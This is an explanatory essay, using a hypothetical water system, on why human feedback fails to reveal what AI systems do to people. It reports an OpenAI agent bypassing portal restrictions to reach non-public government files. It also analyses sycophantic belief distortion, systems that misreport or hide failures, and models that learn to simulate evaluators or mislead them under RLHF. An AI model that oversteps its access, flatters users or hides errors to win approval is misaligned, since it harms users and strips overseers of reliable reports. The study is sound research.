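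Researchers collected 1,000 examples from real conversations and had a large and a small language model revise the answer that the user had objected to, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A third, stronger model checked whether each revision dealt with the user's point. The large model succeeded in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, and the small model in 26% without it and 53% with it.

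In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors so that they would know what was wrong with each answer. A language model took answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about software, mathematics or logic, and damaged each one in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. It also wrote the imaginary user's feedback. With feedback that explained how to fix the error, the large model's success rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. On a smaller sample, telling a model only that its answer was wrong still helped, by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A report of a problem can therefore be useful even if it doesn't suggest a remedy, much as Dewey supposed.

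Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could detect the improvement. They took the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had addressed the problem, and asked the stronger model which revision was better. It preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, and otherwise chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. Changes of style seemed to influence its choices. A developer who relied on this judge could have concluded that using feedback from users made the answers worse.

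The imaginary user's feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it identified the fault more reliably than a real person might. In the real conversations, success meant addressing the feedback, whether or not the user was right. People who checked a sample of these verdicts also agreed only weakly with the checking model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The 34% and 54% depend on the same verdicts, so in some of these cases the judge may have been right and the verdict wrong.

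The study also concerns a different kind of knowledge from the taste of water. Before the experiment, a model filtered out feedback that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, and kept slightly under half of the examples. This filtering makes sense for improving everybody's answers, but it removed much of the feedback on which people have the best claim to authority. Most of the remaining feedback pointed out errors, and the more capable model gained less from it in both experiments. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the benefit of pointing out errors will probably shrink as models make fewer errors that users can spot. Feedback about personal wishes will still be needed, because a model can't work out that a particular user is vegan from being better at cooking.

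### Preferences that adapt

Residents who say they are satisfied may be sincere and well informed, yet their answer may be a poor guide to how well the system serves them. People tend to adjust what they want to what they can get, and philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. A family that has had running water for two hours a day as long as anyone remembers will organise its life around those hours and may never think to complain.

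Adaptation is especially damaging when conditions change slowly. Suppose residents complain only if the water pressure is at least 10% lower than it was a year ago. If the system lowers the pressure by 5% a year, they will never complain, even though they will have lost about 40% of it after ten years. Their feedback is still informative about sudden drops. To learn about the slow decline, the town could ask people who have just moved in from somewhere with better pressure, or ask everyone whether the upstairs shower works instead of whether they are satisfied.

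How much of a problem this is depends on whether "by their own lights" refers to the standards people hold now or those they would hold after living with a better supply. The family with two hours of water may really be doing well by its current standards, in which case its report is accurate, but the report is too favourable by the later ones. The later standards seem right for a child who has never seen a tap that works all day. But using them also gives officials an excuse to overrule anybody who is content with a life the officials would not choose. The hill farmers Wynne interviewed saw the threat in outsiders who did not understand their way of life, though an outsider might think the farmers had merely got used to hard work and a precarious income. Showing that circumstances shaped a preference is not enough to establish adaptation, since, as Dewey also held, society conditions people's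 wants in general. Better evidence would be that people who had tried both arrangements consistently chose the other one.

As Großmann warned, an AI system may itself change people's standards. Suppose the water system also writes the company's messages to customers, and over a few years these persuade residents that taste is a fussy concern and that a low price is what matters. Residents will then give high ratings to cheap water that tastes of metal. Their ratings accurately reflect what they now value, but the town can't treat rising approval as evidence that the water has improved. The condition P(F | E, S) = P(F | E) no longer holds, because the strategy now affects complaints through the messages as well as through the taste.

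Not every such change is a corruption. A leaflet about arsenic also changes what residents care about, and most of them would be glad to have read it. The town could more easily tell the difference if it had recorded what residents wanted before the messages began, or had left some residents out of the mailing. It would still have to decide which set of standards should count, and the feedback alone can't settle that.

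### Are people the authority on their own values?

One defense of feedback against all these doubts is that people cannot be less accurate than an AI system about human values, because the values are theirs. Researchers at Google DeepMind took roughly this position in a forum post, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024). They argued that humans should remain involved in overseeing AI even if AI raters become better overall, partly because human values are a part of the data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. In a later paper with the same title, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) make the claim about human "preferences" instead. That claim is easier to defend but supports less, because a smoker may be the authority on whether she prefers to have another cigarette and still be acting against what she values.

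Charlie Steiner, who commented on the post, objected that people's answers vary with the context rather than giving direct access to some underlying truth, and that turning them into good decisions can take sophisticated interpretation. People sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them, and may even prefer the result of some non-human process. Steiner wrote that this would be a paradox if humans were always accurate about their values. He also expected AI to become good enough to predict human behaviour in new situations.

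Bridgers and colleagues replied that they meant an action is not in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. They had not meant that any randomly chosen group would describe its values well, since time pressure, poor incentives and lack of expertise can all make people inaccurate. They conceded that "accuracy" might have been a misleading word, and suggested saying that humans are by definition the *source* of information about human values. Steiner agreed with that.

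The revised claim is much weaker. A person's temperature is by definition a fact about that person's body, but a thermometer measures it better than the person can feel it. Similarly, people's values can be entirely their own even if someone else, or an AI system, describes them more accurately. The definition supports the premise that people's own standards matter, but whether people know those standards better than anyone else does has to be tested case by case.

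The two sides still disagreed about what to do when people's answers are unreliable. Bridgers and colleagues wanted to improve the answers through deliberation, incentives for careful thought and help from AI. In their example, people would discuss a series of questions, an AI would draft rules from their answers, and the people would criticise the draft until it reflected what they meant. Steiner doubted that this would converge on anything that could be called accurate, because people's conclusions depend on accidents such as what they read and how somebody framed the arguments. He also asked why snap judgements should count for less if they are an important part of being human. He preferred to look for an account of human values that tolerates inconsistency and disagreement.

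Steiner then extended the point about prediction, arguing that a human committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system whose verdict a sufficiently good AI could predict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Steiner added that real people would be easier to manipulate than a prediction built into the AI's own decision-making. Bridgers and colleagues answered that checking whether the predictions are accurate takes human input, and that people would have to keep checking because values change.

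Steiner's argument challenges the claim that first-hand feedback stays useful however much more capable the system is than the people it affects. If a system could predict every complaint perfectly, the complaints would still be informative, but they would add nothing to the prediction. Affected people would then matter as a check on the predictor, and the town might need to consult only a sample of them occasionally.

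No current system predicts people that well, and some of what people report doesn't depend on their values or psychology. A system can predict what a household will say about its water only as accurately as its information about the water allows. If a pipe cracks where there are no sensors, the system will keep predicting that the household is satisfied until someone calls to say the water is brown.

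## Which outcomes escape the people they affect

A household that calls about brown water can tell the town about a problem its sensors missed, but it calls only because the damage reached its tap. A *noticeable outcome* is one that affected people can perceive and connect with the system in time to correct it. A *hidden outcome* is one that they can't perceive, can't connect with the system, or perceive too late. Complaints carry no information about a harm while it stays hidden.

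An outcome can stay hidden because it comes late, affects many people only slightly, can't be traced to the system, is a benefit that never arrived, or changes the beliefs people use to judge it. The water system could produce outcomes of all five kinds.

### Harm that comes after the rating

Suppose the system lowers the aquifer by 30 centimetres a year, and the pumps in the farmers' wells hang six metres below today's water level. The farmers will have water for 20 years, and then many of the wells will run dry at about the same time. The farmers' complaints will be accurate, but if the aquifer refills by only 10 centimetres a year once the system stops overdrawing it, the level will take 60 years to recover. Whether a delay is long enough to hide an outcome depends on how quickly the damage becomes hard to undo. A week's delay makes almost no difference to an aquifer but is far too long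 if the reservoir is poisoned.

Universities offer a good test of delayed outcomes, because students rate a course when it ends and then take harder ones. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to professors at random, so good students couldn't choose the popular professors, and it required follow-on courses, so weak students couldn't skip them. Carrell and West compared three measures of a professor's teaching: students' performance in the professor's own course, their performance in later related courses, and their ratings of the professor.

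Students whose professors got good results in the introductory mathematics course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of professors with more experience, higher rank and the highest degrees in their field did worse at first and better later. In the 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West reported that students' ratings predicted achievement in the current course but poorly predicted achievement in the courses that followed. Students could tell fairly well how the course had gone so far, but they could tell little from that about how well it had prepared them.

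This evidence is limited. Orzel, in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, describes the negative correlation between early and later results as small, and the study covers one military academy. Marks in later courses are only one measure of what a student gained, and they also depend on other things, such as who teaches the later course. This noise would weaken any link with the ratings, but it alone would not explain why good early results went with *worse* later ones. Although the ratings predicted later results poorly, the academy could not have found its best teachers by choosing the lowest-rated ones.

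### Harm too thin to feel

If the water system overcharges 40,000 households by 50 cents a month, they lose $240,000 a year in total. A resident who spotted the error would lose more by spending an hour on the phone than by paying. Harm spread this thinly is easy to find once somebody collects all the bills and adds them up.

Thinly spread illness is much harder to find. Suppose a contaminant causes ten extra cancers a year in a town of 100,000 where doctors normally diagnose about 400. If cases occur independently, the yearly count varies by about 20 (one standard deviation) through chance alone, so ten extra cases are too few to stand out. After ten years the town would expect 4,100 cases instead of 4,000, but chance variation over that period is about 63, so even a perfect count would leave some doubt about whether the contaminant had caused the increase. Asking the patients what made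 them ill wouldn't help, because each of the 410 people diagnosed in a year has about a 2.4% chance of being one of the ten, and the contaminant's effect is visible only in the total.

A well-known example of a possible harm of this kind comes from medical care. Patients often can't judge the quality of their treatment even afterwards, so economists call medical care a credence good. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied 51,946 American adults who answered a national survey of medical spending between 2000 and 2007. The researchers had two years of data on each person, so they could compare satisfaction with later care and spending. For more than 36,000 people, they could also check who had died by the end of 2006.

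Compared with the least satisfied quarter of patients, the most satisfied quarter were less likely to visit an emergency department. But their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher, and they spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their mortality rate was 26% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 53%. The Hospitalist reports that 1,396 people, or 3.8%, died during follow-up. At that rate, a 26% difference is roughly one extra death per hundred patients. No patient could have noticed this difference, and those who died could not revise their ratings.

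The study does not establish that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may come to like them more, which would link satisfaction with death even if the care was excellent. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and earlier use of care, and the results for admissions and spending barely changed when they left out people who rated their health as poor or had three or more chronic diseases. But survey answers can't fully measure how sick someone is. In a response to the study, quoted in the forum thread *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the doctor Brenda Sirovich was concerned that the 26% difference in deaths far exceeded the differences in more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% for hospital admissions. If extra treatment had caused the deaths, one might expect a larger difference in treatment.

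If illness does explain the result, satisfaction may still be informative about care. Among equally ill patients, the satisfied ones might have had better treatment, so a hospital could learn much more by comparing them with the dissatisfied ones than by looking at its average score.

Other studies have found that satisfied patients do better. A review, *Elements of patient satisfaction*, cites research linking satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. Another, *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid $2,698 less on average for major surgery at hospitals that patients rated highly. These findings may conflict less with those of Fenton and colleagues than they seem to, because patients can judge some things better than others. They know whether anyone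 explained what to do when they got home, and a patient who didn't understand may well be back within a month. They have no comparable way to perceive a small change in their risk of dying.

### Effects that nobody can trace

The farmers will notice when their wells start to fail, but in a dry decade they may blame drought. If they do, they will pay for deeper wells and the water company will hear nothing from them. Introducing each change in a random half of the streets would not separate its effect from the drought's, because both halves draw on the same aquifer. The town would need a similar aquifer elsewhere for comparison, or a good model of how much water the aquifer would have lost to drought alone.

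Some actions affect people without giving them anything to notice. On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) was researching public medical spending in Australia. It bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and reached non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

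According to *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства* on the Russian technology site The Geek, OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing its models' behaviour. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, adds that OpenAI sent the notice to the agency's general public email address instead of a security contact. The government made the breach public two weeks later. Its own systems had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why.

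The agent seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and according to Dünya, the information involved consisted of aggregate health statistics and some internal file names. Officials initially listed three more government sites where OpenAI's systems had been active, but later checks showed that this access was normal and reached only public information.

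But for almost three months no Australian outside OpenAI could have objected to the breach, because none of them knew about it. Civic AI expects the people who feel a failure to write the test for it, but nobody felt this one. The obstacle was a lack of information rather than a lack of understanding. Anyone can understand that a program opened files it was not supposed to open, and once the government knew, it quickly conveyed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI could have supplied the missing fact in one email. In such cases feedback depends on disclosure by whoever has the logs, and that may be the organisation with the most to lose. Governments can be slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

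### Benefits that never arrive

Suppose another pumping schedule would have cut every water bill by a tenth, but the system never found it. Residents compare this year's bill with last year's, see no change and have no reason to complain. They are no worse off than last year, but they are worse off than they could have been, and they can't see the bill they would have had under the better schedule. Voters face a similar problem when they judge a government, because they notice relief spending after a flood much more easily than a flood that never happened.

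Feedback can itself cause losses of this kind. Suppose residents can veto any plan that looks strange to them, and the system proposes 100 strange plans, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. The residents can't tell which is which, so they reject 80 of them more or less at random. Of the 20 that go ahead, about eight turn out badly, and everyone remembers those. About 48 of the rejected plans would have helped, but nobody sees the results. Residents who learned from the mistakes they could see would become more cautious, even though they had already rejected more good plans than bad ones.

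Even experts could make this mistake. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators at first suspected an error. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. If the commentators could have vetoed the move, they might well have done so, and nobody would have learned how good it was.

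This kind of discovery is unusually easy in Go, because the game was over within hours and even someone who barely knew the rules could see who had won. The water system's strategies may take decades to produce results, and people will have no equally clear way to tell whether they worked.

At least some people can also understand such strategies. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, cite move 37 as an example of what people might learn from superhuman systems. They studied AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, and extracted concepts (roughly, general ideas about how to play certain positions) from patterns in its internal calculations. They kept only the concepts that they could teach to another AI and that human games did not already seem to contain.

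Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated certain concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though at least one concept was not learned.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers had also selected concepts that were teachable, so the result is weaker evidence about the ones they discarded. Most importantly, the four participants were among the best chess players alive. Ordinary players would probably have needed years of study to understand AlphaZero's solutions. If the same approach worked for pumping schedules, it could help the town's hydrologist recognise a good strategy that looks wrong, but residents would still have to trust the hydrologist's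 judgement.

### When a system changes the beliefs used to judge it

A resident who notices a metallic taste in her tap water might ask the water company's chatbot about it. If she suspects the taste is harmless and the chatbot agrees with whatever people already suspect, she will stop worrying and may give it a thumbs-up. She noticed the outcome and connected it with the right company, but the chatbot persuaded her that there was nothing to report.

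In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on her, or write every message she sends to her boyfriend.

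One language model screened 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and a stronger one rated how serious the potential for harm was in those that remained. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did.

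The researchers also looked for signs that the effect had happened. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018% (about 270). Some of the first group ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs, and most still expressed the beliefs rather than regret. People in the second group had often sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

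To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average for the whole set, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

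The ratings seem to have depended on whether users recognised the harm. A developer can learn from a user who regrets a message and marks the conversation down, but a user who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain and may even be grateful. If the pattern is real, approval of this kind of conversation is evidence of harm, and a developer who knew that could use it. But the developer would first have to identify the false beliefs some other way. More ratings would not reveal them, because users who talk to the same agreeable system can share an error.

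The researchers caution that users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the part that distorted their beliefs. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. The models that classified the conversations made mistakes, although more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and users of other assistants may behave differently. The researchers also acknowledge that people might want to defer to an AI, in which case high ratings for deference would reflect a real preference.

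The study's method of detecting these effects weakens the contrast further. For actions and value judgements, the signs it used often included regret, and a user who writes that she regrets listening to Claude is likely to give a thumbs-down. For false beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a thumbs-up. Part of the difference in ratings therefore came from how the categories were defined. The classifier also saw only the transcript, so it couldn't check whether a user who claimed that someone was stalking her was right. The study is therefore better evidence that ratings can miss harms users haven't recognised than of how often this happens. A model trained on such ratings may also learn to produce more conversations with harms that users don't recognise.

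### Whether understanding shrinks with use

What people can notice depends partly on what they know, and using an AI system may change what they know even if the system never misleads anyone. A farmer who used to measure the water level in his well every month may stop once the company's system sends him a monthly figure. If the figures later go wrong, he will have no measurements of his own to compare them with, so a decline he would once have caught within a season becomes a hidden outcome.

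Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, yet they must still step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

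They describe several ways this could happen with AI agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission tires its users, who start approving its requests without reading them. Experienced programmers come to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never acquire the skill needed to object. The overseer then approves good and bad actions at increasingly similar rates, until approval is very little evidence that an action is good.

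*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is a position paper that relies on other people's studies rather than new data. It describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which provide some of the best evidence on skill. They studied developers learning a new programming library and found that using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving them a significant amount of time on average. This is direct evidence about people learning something new, but weaker evidence about whether experts forget what they already know.

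Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents become more capable again. The first reply is fairly convincing, since following a plan as it unfolds is harder than reading a web page. The second is a forecast, and short experiments can't show how people will supervise agents after ten years of practice. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

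The argument applies more strongly to the water company's operators than to its customers. Most customers never knew how to run a pump, so they have no skill to lose, and using a chatbot won't stop them tasting metal in their water. Losing a skill also may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues don't count people who have GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. The farmer is worse off than these people only because he has lost his one independent check on the system.

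Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do their work without AI, and that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Planting errors would let the town measure how informative its operators' approval is. If they caught 45 of 50 planted errors in the first year and only 30 of 50 in the third, their chance of objecting to a bad action would have fallen from about 90% to 60%, at least for errors like those in the test. But the test can only include errors that someone at the company already knows how to recognise.

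## What happens when a system is trained on feedback it can influence

The complaint rates in the earlier examples depend on both the system and the residents. If a developer trains the system on residents' feedback, its behaviour changes and the rates can change with it, even though the residents respond just as they did before. A thumbs-up that was good evidence of clean water before the training may be no evidence of it afterwards.

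*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target, and training optimizes strongly for its target. In RLHF, an output may score well because it helped people or because it changed what they saw or believed, and no one can tell which from the score alone. If a soothing sentence raises ratings as much as fixing the problem does, training will reinforce the sentence too, even if the system has no wish to deceive.

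### How an honest system loses to a flattering one

Suppose the water company's system handles problems that households report, and tells each household whether it solved the problem. Households can check the result for half the problems, such as low pressure, but not for the other half, such as nitrate in the water. A household gives a thumbs-up if it believes the system solved its problem.

The developer is choosing between an honest version of the system, which always admits its failures, and a flattering version, which admits them only when the household would find out anyway. Both versions solve 70% of each kind of problem.

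| Version | Problems solved | Thumbs-up where households can check | Thumbs-up where they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 140 of 200 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Flattering | 140 of 200 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Training on these ratings favours the flattering version, which raises approval from 70% to 85% without solving any more problems. A thumbs-up about nitrate was perfectly informative under the honest version, because households were repeating what the system had truthfully told them. With the flattering version, they give a thumbs-up whether or not the nitrate is gone, so their approval carries no information about it. Their ratings of water pressure remain as informative as before.

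For problems that households can't check, their feedback F depends on the outcome Y only through the message M that they receive:

P(F | Y) = Σ P(F | M) × P(M | Y)

The sum runs over all possible messages. Households determine P(F | M), how they respond to each message, and the system determines P(M | Y), how often it sends that message after a good or bad outcome. Training can make the feedback uninformative without changing how households respond to each message, by teaching the system to send the same messages whether the outcome is good or bad.

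The flattering version can get better ratings even if it solves fewer problems. Suppose the honest version solves 80% of problems and the flattering one solves 70%. If households can check a share c of the results, the honest version gets 80% approval and the flattering one gets 0.7c + (1 − c), or 1 − 0.3c. The flattering version therefore gets better ratings whenever households can check less than two thirds of the results, and that share falls as systems take on more work that people can't check.

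Scepticism helps somewhat. If households believed fewer than half of the claims they couldn't check, the more competent honest version would score higher, because those claims would count for less in the total. But if the versions were equally competent, the flattering one would still score higher unless households believed none of its claims. Households could remove the incentive by rating an admission of failure as highly as a claim of success, but then their ratings would no longer reward the system for removing nitrate.

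### What people reward when they see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues proved a more general result about RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). A person sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and gives feedback according to the value she expects, which they call G_obs. A developer who assumes that she saw everything will train the system to maximise G_obs instead of G, the true value to her of everything that happened.

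She may misjudge in either direction. The *overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. So

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong. Both compare the trained policy (a system's rule for choosing actions) with the best possible policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and people overestimate it more, on average. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse than the best policy and people underestimate it less. An overjustifying system does worse work in order to give people a more accurate impression of it.

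Suppose RLHF produces a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse. According to the theorem, the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the same events always look the same to the person. This follows from the equation because the trained policy has a higher average G_obs than the best policy but a lower average G, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that people overestimate the trained policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

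In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software packages while a person reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the person sees no message about the second package, she can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she doesn't suspect a hidden error, a log without the error message looks better to her than one with it, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

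In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the person would rather not see. If she assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, RLHF trains the agent to produce the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

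People who are too trusting therefore encourage a system to hide its failures, while people who are too suspicious encourage it to waste resources on looking diligent, such as by spending the town's maintenance budget on water-quality brochures. The analysis also leaves out the more difficult case of systems that tell people how things turned out. The flattering water system does this, as would a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing.

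### Correcting for what people believe

Part of the problem in these examples is that the developer wrongly assumes the person saw everything. As with the robot hand, a developer who knew what the person believed could learn more from her feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the software examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they specified exactly. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them, while a method that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the right answer ambiguous.

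The remaining failure also came from ambiguity. When the second package installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. The person's feedback can therefore reveal only the average value she places on the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so it can't show that she objects to the command.

Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. The developer must know people's beliefs, which features of an action matter to them, and how strongly each feature is actually present. The model of their beliefs must also be *complete*, meaning that the feedback leaves no doubt about the value of anything the system could do. A model is complete if, for example, people's beliefs vary enough to linearly span every possible combination of features.

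Suppose residents rate clear water at 10, assuming it is safe. When the town also asks them about clear water that a laboratory has declared unsafe, they rate it at 3. Clarity is therefore worth 3 and safety 7, so the developer can calculate that safe but cloudy water is worth 7, even if residents would wrongly assume it was dangerous and reject it on sight.

Since the developer can't build an exact model, Lang and Forré also allow a substitute that is complete and *covers* the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. Their preliminary proposal is to build such substitutes from the internal representations of large AI models. A richer substitute is more likely to cover people's real beliefs but less likely to be complete, because the feedback has to distinguish among more possible values.

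These results are theoretical and depend on the assumption that the developer's model of people's beliefs stays accurate during training. If the water system's messages gradually make residents more trusting, and the model doesn't include this change, training will again reward flattery. Training a system to provide safe water also requires someone to know whether the water is safe. The residents don't know, and the developer may not either, although the system might have this information.

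### Asking the system what it knows

A *latent variable* is a fact about the world that the person giving feedback cannot observe directly, such as the nitrate level in a glass of water. In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes about such facts. A solution would let people who can't follow a system's strategy ask the system whether that strategy will harm them and get an honest answer.

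In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is the system's best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. But if a system has enough information to determine the answer and is capable enough to use it, its honest answers will also be truthful. A developer might therefore reward true answers to questions that people can check, and hope that the system will also be honest about the rest.

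Suppose the town trains a system on 1,000 questions about its water, and the laboratory's verdict on every one is correct. An honest system answers each question with its own best guess. An *evaluation simulator*, as Friedl and colleagues call it, answers with whatever it expects the laboratory to conclude. Both get all 1,000 questions right. The town then asks about a new contaminant that the laboratory's equipment can't detect. The honest system answers that the water is dangerous, while the simulator answers that it is safe, because the laboratory would pass it. More training questions of the original kind wouldn't have revealed this difference, because both systems would have answered them correctly.

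The theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator is always right during training, the honest system and the simulator, which matches the evaluator, give the same answers throughout training. A training strategy is *indifferent* between capable systems if it might produce any system that does as well as possible in training. Such a strategy might produce either the honest system or the simulator, and the two will disagree if the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere outside training. So no indifferent strategy that relies only on feedback about the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

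Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, a system that gets the highest possible reward in all circumstances must be an evaluation simulator, because an honest system loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong. This holds for almost all settings in which the system's answer affects only its reward. So a system can end up repeating people's mistakes without influencing anybody, unlike the flattering water system.

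Random mistakes in feedback are less dangerous than shared ones because a system can't learn to predict them, so honesty may still earn it the best feedback. Asking more people averages out the random mistakes but leaves the shared ones, which makes them easier for the system to learn.

The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator. Real training methods probably find some solutions more easily than others. Honesty might be easier to learn, because a simulator has to model the laboratory as well as the water. But if the laboratory follows simple rules, predicting its verdict might be easier than working out the truth. The theorem also leaves open whether methods that use a system's internal calculations could work, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

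The theorem identifies a rival to honesty that correct feedback can't penalise, which is more specific than the general point that any limited set of data fits more than one rule. If the theorem showed only the general point, someone could object that the same is true of examinations, which are useful even though they can't guarantee that a doctor will be honest with patients.

The town could try to tell the two systems apart by secretly adding a harmless substance that the laboratory would miss, then asking each system whether it is in the water. A system that predicts the laboratory's conclusions would answer no, and the town could mark that answer wrong. But a system that predicts what the laboratory and the person who added the substance would conclude together would still pass.

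### Whether training misleads real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after the model was trained. They trained two language models, both small by the standards of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

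Wen and colleagues used two versions of the training signal for the question-answering model. One came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from a reward model that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

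| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse after training than a coin toss would have. If they accepted 80% of correct answers both before and after training, their acceptance would have nearly doubled the odds that an answer was correct before training but raised them by only about a quarter afterwards.

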